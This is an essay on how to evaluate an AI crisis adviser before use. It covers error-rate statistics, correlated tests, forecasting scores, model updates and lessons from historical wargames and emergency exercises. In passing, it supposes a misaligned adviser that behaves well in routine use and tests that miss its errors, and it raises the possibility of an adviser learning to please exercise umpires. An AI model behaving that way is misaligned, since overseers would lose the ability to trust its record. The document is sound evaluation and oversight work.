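By the end of its year, the secretariat will have several hundred scored pieces of advice. What they prove about the adviser depends on how many severe errors the graders found, how many runs there were, and how similar the runs were. Even if the graders found no severe errors, the record proves less than most people expect.

### A spotless record

If an adviser makes a severe error with probability *p* in each run, independently of the other runs, the chance of *n* runs without a severe error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An adviser with a 5 per cent error rate would still complete 60 runs without a severe error about one time in 22.

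Statisticians usually report a 95 per cent upper bound, which is the highest error rate that would still produce a clean record one time in 20. For *n* runs, this is the error rate *p* at which (1 − *p*)^*n* equals 0.05. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to e^(−*pn*), so *pn* has to be about 3 and the bound is about 3/*n*. Sixty clean runs are therefore consistent with an error rate of up to 5 per cent, and 300 clean runs with a rate of up to 1 per cent. The adviser's true error rate may be far lower, but 300 clean runs are too few to show that.

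Even if only 1 per cent of an adviser's answers contain a severe error, leaders who ask it for advice every day during a month-long blockade have a 26 per cent chance of receiving at least one such answer.

The bound rises with each severe error, to about 4.7/*n* for one error in *n* runs and about 6.3/*n* for two. For 300 runs, those bounds are 1.6 and 2.1 per cent. If the graders find 15 severe errors in 300 runs, the true rate is probably between 3 and 8 per cent, even if every grade is right.

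### Ten runs of the same story

The secretariat's runs are not independent, because the ten runs in a family share one basic situation. An adviser that understands customs zones will probably handle all ten well, so a tenth success adds little evidence to the first nine.

The standard correction for this in survey statistics is to divide the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs in a family and *ρ* is the correlation within it. A correlation of 0 means the runs in a family are no more alike than runs from different families, and a correlation of 1 means all the runs in a family come out the same. With ten runs per family and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so 300 runs give about as much information as 55 independent ones.

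| Correlation within a family | 300 runs are worth about | Upper bound if all are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1 per cent |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9 per cent |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.5 per cent |
| 1 | 30 | 10 per cent |

These bounds are approximate because the exact figures depend on how errors cluster. The secretariat can't measure that from a clean record, which contains no errors. It could estimate the clustering from smaller faults, such as missed warning signs, and assume that severe errors cluster in a similar way.

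Two of the ten runs in each family are red-team versions, which testers can't use to estimate an error rate. Because of the correction, leaving them out loses little. The record falls from 300 runs to 240, but those 240 are still worth about 53 independent runs. Writing new families helps much more than repeating old ones. With 60 families of five runs each, the same 300 runs would be worth 100 independent runs, and a record with no errors would put an upper bound of 3 per cent on the error rate. Somebody would have to write 30 more scenario files, and a naval officer would have to read them.

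When there are some errors to count, testers can use a computer to account for the fact that cases from the same family are related. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of the risks that AI agents pose in office work, builds its cases from 76 source tasks. To estimate how uncertain its results are, it draws 76 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the cases from each task together. It repeats this 5,000 times. The secretariat could do the same with its 30 families. If the severe-error rate varies widely between draws, a few families largely determine the result.

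### Is the adviser better than the staff?

Leaders may care less about the adviser's error rate than about whether it beats their existing staff. That takes even more evidence, because both rates are uncertain. Suppose the staff make severe errors in 10 per cent of cases and the adviser in 5 per cent. Testers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 per cent chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. The number of independent runs each group needs is then

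*n* = 7.85 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)²,

which comes to about 430. The 7.85 reflects those two chances, the middle bracket measures how much the results vary by luck, and the last term is the squared difference between the rates.

The secretariat has planned 20 sessions in which officials work without the AI. Running 430 sessions with four officials each would take 1,720 working days, a year's work for eight officials. If the sessions come in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, the requirement rises to more than 2,300 sessions for each group, which no secretariat will run.

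Smaller tests can still be informative. Giving the staff and the adviser the same scenarios helps if they tend to get the same ones wrong. If four fifths of the adviser's severe errors fall in scenarios that the staff also get wrong, about 220 shared scenarios are enough. Larger differences are easier to detect, and about 72 independent runs in each group would distinguish a severe-error rate of 5 per cent from one of 20 per cent. Graders can also score quality, which varies in every run, whereas severe errors are rare and most runs provide almost no information about them.

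### What software engineers concluded

Engineers faced the same statistical problem when computers began to fly aircraft and shut down reactors. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would wait to see a failure in software with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*).

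Fixing bugs during testing did not make the method practical. Butler and Finelli took the failure rates of a real program as its first few bugs were removed and projected them forward. The program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the last of those bugs alone would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli's calculation has one exception, for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 16 days. A crisis adviser also acts rarely, but they point out that somebody has to decide whether each answer is correct. For such an adviser, 3,000 independent runs without a severe error are enough to show a severe-error rate below 0.1 per cent. If each run takes two days of an official's time, that would occupy about 28 officials for a year.

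Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They concluded that someone with no prior opinion of a program, after watching it run for some time without failure, should give it an even chance of running for the same time again. More generally, after a period *t*₀ without failure, the chance of surviving a further period *t* is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). Counting runs instead of hours, an adviser that has completed 55 independent runs without a severe error has an 85 per cent chance of getting through the next ten without one, but only an even chance of getting through the next 55.

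That formula suggests promising reliability only for short periods. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this might work for a new type of aircraft. Nobody can show in advance that it will fly safely for its whole life, but regulators can ask for enough confidence that the few aircraft in service during the first six months will be safe. Experience from those months then provides evidence for the next six. The secretariat could likewise vouch for its adviser for the next few uses and decide again afterwards.

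Littlewood and Strigini also found that repairs bring diminishing returns. In tests of one command and control system, the average time between failures increased less than fourfold while the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. Testers soon find the faults that cause frequent failures, so later fixes remove faults that cause failures less often. A fix can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one.

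Crisis advice doesn't need to be as reliable as flight software, because the staff it would assist also make mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini argue similarly that surgeons are fallible enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. Leaders can therefore reasonably ask for a severe-error rate of 1 or 2 per cent. If the correlation is 0.5, 30 families of ten runs can't prove that a system meets even that modest standard.

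### Adding what testers already know

The secretariat will know something about the adviser before the first run. Its developer may have published other tests, and the staff may have used it for routine work. Bayesian statistics can combine such knowledge with new results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible error rate, and nobody can honestly supply those probabilities.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less of the assessor. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 70 per cent confident that the error rate is no higher than 1 per cent". The method then considers every set of beliefs consistent with that statement and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer.

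Suppose the secretariat wants to claim that the severe-error rate is below 5 per cent. The most pessimistic belief consistent with the statement puts a 70 per cent chance on a rate of exactly 1 per cent and a 30 per cent chance on a rate just above 5 per cent. An adviser with a 1 per cent rate would complete 55 independent runs without a severe error 57.5 per cent of the time, and one with a 5 per cent rate would do so 6 per cent of the time. After 55 such runs, confidence that the rate is below 5 per cent is therefore 0.7 × 0.575 / (0.7 × 0.575 + 0.3 × 0.06), or about 96 per cent.

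| Confidence before testing | Claim: rate below 5 per cent, after 55 clean runs | Claim: rate below 1 per cent, after 55 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 91 per cent | 62 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 96 per cent | 79 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 99 per cent | 94 per cent |

In the right-hand column, the assessor starts 90 per cent confident that the rate is 0.1 per cent or lower. Most of the final confidence in this stronger claim comes from the assessor's starting opinion. Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion about very reliable software, where a short test can support a strong claim only if the assessor already nearly believed it. A supplier's brochure is a poor reason to start at 90 per cent. Good behaviour in routine work is also a poor reason if the worry is misalignment, because a misaligned adviser would behave well there too.

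Salako and Zhao also show that a long clean record can lower confidence. Suppose the assessor gives a 70 per cent chance to an error rate of 1 per cent, a 20 per cent chance to a bad adviser whose errors the tests would reveal, and a 10 per cent chance to a bad adviser whose errors they would miss, because the cases are too easy or the judge overlooks the errors. After 40 clean independent runs, confidence in the adviser rises to 79 per cent. After 300 it falls to about 26 per cent, because an adviser with a 1 per cent error rate should have made about three severe errors by then. A bad adviser whose errors the tests miss is now the more likely explanation.

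The fall in confidence depends on assuming that a good adviser errs 1 per cent of the time. If a good adviser might be flawless, clean runs never reduce confidence, but in this example they can't raise it above 88 per cent. To get past that limit, the assessor has to check the test itself. If the judge catches the flawed papers that the red team planted, and other advisers fail some of the scenarios, the assessor can reduce the 10 per cent.

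### Four sources of evidence

Besides running exercises, the secretariat can build a track record by replaying past crises, scoring forecasts about real events, and letting the adviser run in the background during real events. The numbers in the table are plausible guesses for one year.

| Source | Cases in a year | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises | 300 | Testers can include the worst crises | An umpire decides what happens |
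| Past crises | A few dozen | Real decisions had real consequences | The model may know the ending |
| Forecasts | Several hundred | Reality decides who was right | They test one part of advice |
| Shadow running | About 25 | Real reports arrive in real time | Most events are minor |

Adding up different kinds of cases would be a mistake, because 300 accurate election forecasts don't make a naval recommendation any safer. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining different kinds of evidence gives somewhat more confidence than one kind alone, but not dramatically more. The different kinds are more useful as checks on one another. For example, an adviser that does very well in exercises but forecasts badly may have learned to please the exercise umpires.

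### Past crises and models that know the ending

Tests on past crises need no umpire, but the model may have learned how those crises ended from histories, memoirs and newspaper archives, a problem testers call contamination. For example, a model that advises President Kennedy in October 1962 to choose a naval quarantine over air strikes may be repeating the history of the Cuban missile crisis.

Replacing names with labels, as Li and colleagues did, does little to disguise a historical crisis if its details are distinctive. Testers can instead change a fact so that the historical choice would now be bad. If the adviser still recommends that choice, it is probably relying on memory. Testers can also compare the adviser's scores on events from before and after its training data end, since a large drop on the later events suggests that memory was helping.

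The most reliable remedy is to test only on events that happened after the training data end. The testers also have to block live web searches, because a search for background on a crisis may return an article written after it was over. The supplier should confirm the end date in writing and say whether later updates added newer text. The drawback is a small sample. If the data end a year before the test, the secretariat has only one year of events to choose from, and most of that year's crises will not involve blockades.

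An adviser's score also depends on which events the testers choose. Most famous crises went wrong, so an adviser that always predicts disaster will score well on them. As in the exercises, the testers should include standoffs that ended quietly, which are harder to find because few people wrote about them.

### One memo about Iran

The World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* (2026) illustrates these problems. In it, Alex de Waal, a research professor at Tufts University, describes asking Anthropic's Claude to write a memo from the national security adviser to the president, using only public material from 26 February 2026 or earlier. The memo was to set out the possible results of joining Israel in an attack on Iran that began with killing the Supreme Leader.

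Claude took about four minutes. It gave a 10 to 15 per cent chance to a rapid political collapse in Iran, 40 to 50 per cent to a prolonged regional war, and 35 to 45 per cent to a stalemate in which hardliners consolidated power. It rated a deal with factions of the Revolutionary Guards very unlikely. It also warned that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz before the military situation became clear, a danger the administration reportedly underestimated.

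De Waal checked that every source the memo cited was dated 26 February or earlier. This was sensible, but it can't show what the model had learned in training, and he doesn't say which version of Claude he used or when its training data ended. He also wrote the question after the war had begun, and its wording helped the model. It named the form the attack would take and asked how Iran would retaliate, which an adviser in February would have had to think of asking.

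Even without hindsight, the memo would be weak evidence. Analysts have known about Iran's threat to close the strait for decades, so a mediocre adviser would probably have mentioned it too. Suppose a good adviser would give this warning 95 per cent of the time and a poor one 70 per cent. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should then be 58 per cent confident that the adviser is good. Ten independent successes of the same kind would raise that to about 95 per cent. The memo's probabilities are also hard to score, because it put the combined probability of a long war and a stalemate at between 75 and 95 per cent, and people could argue for years about which of those had occurred.

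De Waal doesn't present the memo as proof and lets readers draw their own conclusions. His method would become a real test if someone fixed a list of 50 decisions before seeing any answers, included some in which the bold option worked, ran each several times on a model whose training ended before the decisions were made, and gave the same questions to human experts.

### Scoring forecasts

Forecasts provide the fastest-growing record because they can be scored against what happens, without an umpire. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the adviser gives an 80 per cent chance that a neighbour will release a detained ship by Friday. If the ship is released, the score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If it isn't, the score is 0.8², or 0.64. Testers average the scores over many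 questions, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about events that have not yet happened. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, had a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081, where lower is better. The best AI model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The best models already forecast better than the general public, and would match superforecasters in late 2026 if they kept improving at a constant rate. Developers have released much stronger models since, so the gap may already have closed. An office should check the current ranking before relying on either kind of forecaster.

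If the difference between two forecasters' scores typically varies by about 0.15 from question to question, a tester needs roughly 440 independent questions to detect an average gap of 0.02. A tester could collect that many within a year, provided they don't all concern the same war.

Low scores can also mislead. If an exchange of fire follows 2 per cent of naval standoffs, someone who says "2 per cent" every time averages a Brier score of 0.02, which looks very good but gives leaders no warning of the dangerous standoffs. The secretariat should therefore compare the adviser with a forecaster who always states the historical average, and look separately at the cases where the forecast event happened.

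Even an excellent forecaster may be a poor adviser. Much of the work in a crisis is deciding which questions to ask, and forecasting tournaments don't test this because the organisers write the questions. Leaders mostly need conditional forecasts, such as what a neighbouring state will do if they send a frigate, and only forecasts whose condition came true can be scored. Forecasting also doesn't produce new options or decide how many lives a port is worth. A good forecasting record is a reason to trust an adviser's probabilities, but the rest of its advice needs separate evidence.

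### Running in the shadows

In shadow running, the adviser gives advice on real events, and officials record and score it but don't use it. The secretariat could start with small events, such as a detained fishing boat, a port strike or a warship passing too close to a ferry. The adviser has to work with the late, contradictory reports that real offices receive, and nobody has to invent an outcome. An official who isn't handling the event should keep the advice sealed until it is over. Otherwise the advice will influence the decision, and the adviser will be scored partly on an outcome it helped to cause.

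A recommendation is hard to score when leaders do something else. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a similar problem with driverless cars. If a safety monitor brakes and nothing bad follows, the outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and their answer depends on their model of the other drivers. In a crisis, they would have to model a foreign navy instead, and the reconstruction would be little more than an opinion. The secretariat should therefore leave scoring the recommendations to expert graders, as it does in the exercises.

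Salako and Muhammad's main finding is that logs that count failures without recording their type can support dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. A blockade adviser's log should distinguish a false alarm that sends out a frigate from a missed warning that leaves a tanker in a minefield. Adding the error types later from memory would be much less reliable.

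Small events build up a record slowly. Twenty-five in a year without a severe error would leave an upper bound of about 11 per cent on the rate of such errors, and even that figure is too favourable to the adviser, because a dispute over a fishing boat offers few chances to make one. Shadow running is better for finding faults that exercises miss, such as confusion over a badly translated message, than for proving that severe errors are rare.

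### When the supplier changes the model

All of this evidence is about one version of the adviser. Suppliers replace their models every few months and may adjust them in between without announcing it. If the secretariat spends a year testing one version, its leaders may be using a different one when they face a blockade.

An old model's track record can support claims about a newer model if the newer one is at least as good, and regulators accept similar arguments for medical devices and railways. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that this support is limited. Even an assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse can claim only the old system's error rate until new tests come in. Treating the old system's record as the new system's own gives results that are too optimistic.

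The claim weakens a great deal when the secretariat is less sure that an update has not made the system worse. Suppose the old record gives 95 per cent confidence in a severe-error rate of 5 per cent or less, and the secretariat is 90 per cent sure that the new version is no worse. On the most pessimistic reading, the expected error rate of the new version is 19 per cent. Twenty independent runs of the new version without a severe error bring this down to about 5.3 per cent. Under the same assumptions, no number of further clean runs can bring it below 5 per cent, because the claim still depends on the old record. A modest new test can therefore restore most of the confidence lost through the update, but supporting a rate below 5 per cent requires a fresh record or stronger evidence about the old version.

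The size of the change matters as well. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) observes that when engineers modify a system, doubt about the effect of the change often outweighs everything they knew about the old version. Littlewood and Strigini thought that small steps could build trust when each part's effect on the whole is simple and well understood. Retraining a language model can alter its behaviour anywhere, so a supplier's description of an update as minor is weak evidence that the model's advice on blockades is unchanged. A reasonable policy for the secretariat might look like this.

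| What changed | What happens to the old record |
|---|---|
| Nothing except the computers it runs on | It carries over, after a few repeated runs to confirm |
| The adviser's instructions, search tools or reference files | It carries over provisionally, after one new run in every family |
| The model, from the same supplier | It is a reason to begin testing, and the count of clean runs restarts |
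| The supplier | It doesn't carry over |
| Training that used the secretariat's scenarios | Only results on unseen families count |

One run in each of the 30 families makes a useful quick check. A version with a 10 per cent severe-error rate would pass without a severe error only about 4 per cent of the time, but a version with a 5 per cent rate would pass 21 per cent of the time. Testers should therefore avoid rerunning the check on one update after another until a version passes. If five versions each have a 5 per cent severe-error rate, there is a 70 per cent chance that at least one will pass. The file should show every version the secretariat tested, including the failures.

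The contract can prevent some of this trouble by requiring the supplier to keep the tested version available for a year, announce every change and let the secretariat run the old and new versions side by side. But leaders will then sometimes have to use an older adviser when a more capable one is on the market, which will be hard to defend if the older one makes a mistake.

The conditions of use can change while the model stays the same, for example when a new government takes power next door. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) studies a car that has driven safely in winter and must now be approved for summer. In its example, which assumes 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure could replace about 120 summer ones, and adding more winter scenarios soon stopped helping.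 The paper leaves software updates for later work, so this ratio doesn't show how much an old model's record counts for a new one. The ratio also depends on good data on weather and traffic, and nobody has comparable statistics for how a new government will behave in a blockade.

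## How well past rehearsals prepared people for real crises

Good results in exercises should reassure leaders only if they predict performance in a real crisis, a link testers call transfer. There seems to be no public comparison of an AI adviser's rehearsals with its later advice in a crisis, so the nearest evidence comes from people. Armed forces and emergency services have rehearsed for well over a century, and several times they then faced the event they had rehearsed or something close to it.

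### The naval games before the Pacific war

Between the world wars, the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, taught officers mainly through games, many of them about a war with Japan. Players whose ships were out of sight of each other sat apart and communicated by written message. The last game of each year lasted a month. Chester Nimitz, a student there in the early 1920s, went on to command the Pacific fleet. In 1960 he told a class at the college that officers had fought the war so often in the game rooms that only the kamikazes, pilots who deliberately crashed into ships, had surprised them.

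*Winning a Future War* (Friedman, 2017), a history based on all the surviving records of the senior course's games, supports much of this. The navy had expected to steam straight to the Philippines. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, Friedman explains that an evaluator's comments on the 1933 game led the head of the navy to revise the plan to a slower advance that seized island bases on the way. American forces carried out that plan in 1943–45. The games also showed that battles would use up aircraft very quickly and often put carriers' flight decks out of action, so the navy arranged to train large numbers of pilots and built decks that crews could repair quickly. Japan did neither, and its naval air force collapsed once its experienced pilots were dead.

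Nimitz's remark is still too generous. Hanley (2017), in *Planning for the Kamikazes*, calls it an overstatement, and another essay from the Hoover Institution treats it as part of a myth. Friedman himself lists many things the games missed. No surviving game included the attack on Pearl Harbor, and the College's way of weighing gains against losses discouraged players from such a risky raid. The games also left out radar, the struggle for Guadalcanal, and a war that forced the navy to divide its fleet between two oceans.

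The games often included Japanese torpedo attacks at night, so officers had learned to expect them. But the navy did little night training at sea, because it was dangerous and therefore politically unacceptable. Its crews lacked the skill to deal with the attacks, and its ships suffered badly in the night battles around the Solomon Islands in 1942 and 1943.

In the games, the officers who played Japan had Japanese ships and bases but thought like Americans. The US Navy replaced the pilots it lost, so its commanders wrongly assumed that Japan did too. They had played in the games, but nothing there had challenged this belief. In June 1944 American fighters destroyed most of the Japanese aircraft sent against them in the Philippine Sea, but commanders still regarded the surviving carriers as a great threat. At Leyte Gulf that October, Japan used those nearly empty carriers as bait. Admiral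 William Halsey went after them, which left destroyers and small escort carriers to protect the American landing from a powerful Japanese surface fleet.

Japan's navy also used wargames, and its leaders credited them with helping to win the war against Russia in 1904–05. But according to CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow*, the later games took on a deterministic quality, which is a weakness when a real opponent can act differently. The best-known example is the game that Japanese admirals played before the Battle of Midway in 1942. In the usual story, an umpire ruled that American bombers had sunk Japanese carriers, and a senior admiral overruled him. A few weeks later, American aircraft sank four Japanese carriers in the battle. The story comes mainly from a memoir that historians have found unreliable on other points, so it is weak evidence that the game predicted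 the defeat. Historians do agree, according to the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021), that Japan's planners had become overconfident by that spring.

Friedman also compares Newport with the Royal Navy's staff college, whose students in the 1930s heard one lecture on naval aviation and played one game. He thinks the difference shows in how the two navies fought. The navies also differed in money, industry and distance from their enemies, so the comparison cannot show how much the games contributed. The best-supported claim is that the games had their effect through the officers who played them. By the start of the war, 99 per cent of the US Navy's admirals had attended the College. They had a year to absorb its lessons and often two decades to apply them.

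### Officials who rejected their own game

Between 1962 and 1967 the Pentagon ran the Sigma games, in which senior officials played out American options in Vietnam. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) covers the series. According to the archive's description of the Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma I-64 Final Report*, the April 1964 game had three teams of about 15 players, two moves, and umpires who ruled by judgement. Officials played another game in late summer that year, a few months before the United States began sustained bombing of North Vietnam.

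Although the scenarios, rules and players changed from game to game, the American team kept trying to bomb the North into giving up. It failed each time, and the war dragged on. As early as 1962, the players on the communist side said they had set out to win even if it took years, while the Americans seemed to be trying not to lose. Final reports also warned that American public opinion might matter more than the American team had allowed for. The real war was long and costly, and became deeply unpopular in the United States.

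John McCone, the director of the CIA, and George Ball, a senior official at the State Department, both recorded that the games had lowered their confidence in bombing. Ball asked the secretary of state in writing why the government was considering air attacks after a game had just shown that they would not work. Other officials, including the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, dismissed the games as useless and biased. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results went beyond McNamara to President Johnson. The Los Angeles Times' *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (1985) counted Johnson among the leaders who ignored the findings, but he may never have seen them.

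Critics mainly complained that the games gave too little weight to air power. The complaint was fair, because the umpires had decided what the bombs achieved. The umpires turned out to be right, but in 1964 officials had no scored record of their earlier judgements, so each could trust or dismiss the games according to what he already thought about bombing.

### The missing buses in New Orleans

The US emergency agency FEMA and Louisiana officials had worried for years that a slow, strong hurricane would flood New Orleans. In July 2004, more than 300 people from federal, state and local bodies spent eight days rehearsing for one, called Hurricane Pam. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate's 2006 report on Katrina, traces what happened to each lesson from the exercise.

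Much of the rehearsal was useful. FEMA staff passed around copies of the draft plan as the storm approached, and the medical triage centres that planners had refined in follow-up workshops treated many survivors. Rescue crews followed the plan's idea of dropping people on the nearest dry ground for others to take to safety. But often nobody came, and survivors waited for days without food or water.

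The planners knew that the transport for this second stage did not exist. At a workshop in July 2005 they reported that transport planning was less than 10 per cent done, and they called for 600 buses and 1,200 drivers to be in place 50 hours before landfall. A city official told them that New Orleans had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. The city, state and federal governments did not solve the problem in the month that remained.

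Officials cut pre-storm evacuation and five other subjects from the exercise because FEMA thought the original proposal too expensive. The state also believed its own evacuation plans were sound, which contributed to the decision. A follow-up session planned for September 2004 was postponed because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel. Some gaps in preparation therefore came from the exercise's design, and others from officials not finishing the work. The president of the company that ran the exercise told senators that it still saved lives. She had an interest in saying so, but FEMA's former head of response also thought the response would have gone worse without it.

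The exercise's scenario had 67,000 deaths, more than 30 times the number Katrina killed, but it correctly predicted that rescuers would run short of transport.

### Pandemic exercises and the playbook on the shelf

In October 2016 about 950 British officials took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of a severe influenza pandemic. They concluded that the country's plans and resources were not sufficient for such a pandemic. One weak point was that social care would struggle to take in patients discharged from hospitals. In the spring of 2020 English hospitals discharged about 25,000 people into care homes, many without a Covid-19 test.

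The public inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic reported in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The country's plans assumed influenza and gave little thought to using mass testing, tracing and quarantine to stop a new virus from spreading. In 2016, before the Cygnus influenza exercise, officials had held a much smaller one on MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, and had noted the need for tracing and quarantine. By June 2020 they had completed only eight of the 22 recommendations from Cygnus, and completing the rest would still have left the country preparing for influenza.

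The US health department ran a similar exercise, Crimson Contagion, from January to August 2019. In its scenario, travellers brought a new influenza virus home from China and 586,000 Americans died. A draft report that October described confusion over which agency was in charge and shortages of masks and ventilators, and both problems returned within six months. Holdeman, a former emergency manager in Washington state, likened the case to Pam and wrote that "lessons learned" from exercises usually end up as "lessons observed", because nobody acts on them. Officials also had very little time to act on the draft, since factories could not have supplied the country with ventilators between October and March.

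The American government also had a playbook. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, National Security Council staff wrote a 69-page guide to the early response to dangerous new diseases, including new coronaviruses. It listed the questions officials should ask at each stage, such as whether health workers had enough protective equipment, and which agency should answer them. Politico reported in March 2020 that the Trump administration had not followed it. Officials called it outdated and said newer plans had replaced it. Nobody in the new administration was responsible for the playbook or stood to lose anything if it went unused. Since nobody used it, its quality remains unknown.

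### Refloating the fleet

In the summer of 2002 the US military spent about $250 million on Millennium Challenge, an exercise that combined computer simulation with live forces and involved some 13,500 people. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy side, which represented a country in the Persian Gulf region. He sent orders by motorcycle so that the Americans could not intercept them, then attacked the fleet with many cruise missiles and small boats. In the simulation, he sank 16 ships, including an aircraft carrier.

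The organisers refloated the ships and carried on. That was defensible because thousands of troops were waiting to practise the next stage, and some of their defenders argued that the simulation had put the fleet unrealistically close to shore. The organisers were less justified in then ordering Van Riper's side to switch on radars so that American forces could destroy them, and in restricting when it could fire. Van Riper gave up his command in protest. Officials later announced that the exercise had validated the military's new ideas about warfare, although the opposing side had no longer been free to defeat them.

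Iraq had hardly any navy, so the invasion the following year did not test Van Riper's attack, and the exercise alone cannot show whether he was right about the fleet. It does show how an organisation that has paid for a test can turn a failure into a pass without faking any numbers. The secretariat could face the same problem if a supplier responds to a severe error by calling the scenario unrealistic and asking for another run. The supplier may be right, and the secretariat can allow the rerun provided that both results go into the report.

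### What reviews and rankings add

Reviews of many exercises should give a steadier answer than famous cases, but they mostly don't measure how people perform in real crises. In 2017 Skryabina and colleagues reviewed the published research on exercises for health emergencies. Participants generally gained knowledge and confidence, and the exercises exposed gaps in plans, but very few studies followed participants into a real emergency. In 2020 Skryabina and colleagues studied health workers who had responded to a terrorist attack. Those who had taken part in exercises reported feeling better prepared, but the study did not measure whether their patients did better. People who volunteer for exercises may also be more confident to begin with.

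In October 2019, two months before the first known cases of Covid-19, the Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on their ability to handle epidemics. The United States ranked first and Britain second, and both later suffered heavy losses. New Zealand ranked 35th, and fewer of its people died in 2020 than in a normal year.

Two large studies reached different conclusions about whether better-prepared countries fared better. A 2022 study in The Lancet compared 177 countries and found no meaningful link between scores on a preparedness index and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. A 2023 study by Ledesma and colleagues in BMJ Global Health compared the index with excess deaths, the number above what would be normal. After adjusting for each population's age and for deaths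 that governments had failed to count, it found that better-prepared countries had fewer excess deaths. Some of these researchers had helped to build the index, which is a reason for caution. But the adjustments make sense, because poor countries tend to have younger people and worse death records, so raw figures make them look safer than they were.

The two studies had conflicting results on whether a higher index score meant fewer deaths, and the question is still unsettled because they measured deaths differently. The first used deaths as a share of infections, and the second used deaths above the normal level. The index scored laboratories and plans, but it could not score whether leaders would use them.

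### Whether a game can predict anything

Wargame scholars have argued for decades about how much a game can teach about the world. Peter Perla, whose *The Art of Wargaming* (1990) is a standard text, thinks a game is about the decisions people make and cannot be repeated like a laboratory experiment. He would combine games with mathematical analysis and field exercises, so that each can expose errors in the others. In this view, the night battles in the Solomons show what happens when officers play wargames but don't do enough exercises.

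Political scientists have since tried to learn more from wargames by running them many times. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) argue that wargames can be a research method for events too rare or too secret to observe, especially if researchers change one feature and hold the rest steady. They acknowledge that results depend on who plays, and that players know the consequences are not real. Panda and Reddie defend games on similar grounds. Nobody has seen two states fight a nuclear war, so there is no record to check predictions against, but researchers can collect evidence of how people reason under pressure.

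Hanley thinks that predicting a battle's outcome from a game is "exceedingly problematic", because too much lies outside the players' control, but that players have often correctly identified the factors that would decide it. Newport's record fits this view well, since its players foresaw aircraft losses and the need for bases but not the course of the war. Pam fits too, since its predicted death toll was badly wrong but its participants foresaw the problem of missing buses. Hanley's claim is hard to test, though, because an enthusiast can usually find, after the event, some factor that the players had mentioned.

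The secretariat could test Hanley's claim on its adviser by having the adviser predict, before each shadow run on a real event, which three factors will decide the result. After the event, officials who have not seen the predictions would name their own three factors, and the number of matches would show how often the adviser was right. Staff could also make predictions beforehand, to show whether people could have done as well.

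Hanley also describes a technique that the Naval War College adopted in 2003. One team learns the other's plan and responds to it, then the roles reverse, and the teams repeat this until neither can improve its position by changing its plan. An officer playing the neighbour could test the adviser's escort plan this way. The resulting plan would no longer depend on surprising the neighbour, though it would be tested only against tactics the player thought of.

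Panda and Reddie point out that games played entirely by AI models produce data about the models and little evidence about people. This is a serious defect for a historian of nuclear crises. It matters less to the secretariat, which wants to learn about a model, as long as people play the neighbour often enough to keep the scenarios realistic.

### The cases nobody remembers

The famous cases are all flawed as evidence because people picked them out after they knew what had happened. A journalist who wants to know whether anyone foresaw a pandemic will search the archives for exercises about pandemics, not for exercises about disasters that never happened.

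Suppose 100 crises each followed an exercise. In 80 cases the exercise had revealed a serious weakness, and the response failed in 60 of them. In the other 20 the exercise had found nothing serious, and the response failed in 15. The response failed three quarters of the time in both groups, so a warning from the exercise did not help predict failure. A book about only the 60 failures that followed a warning would be an alarming account of ignored warnings, but it would not show this. Exercise designers like to push a system until it breaks, so most exercises produce a warning, and the cases without one are needed for comparison.

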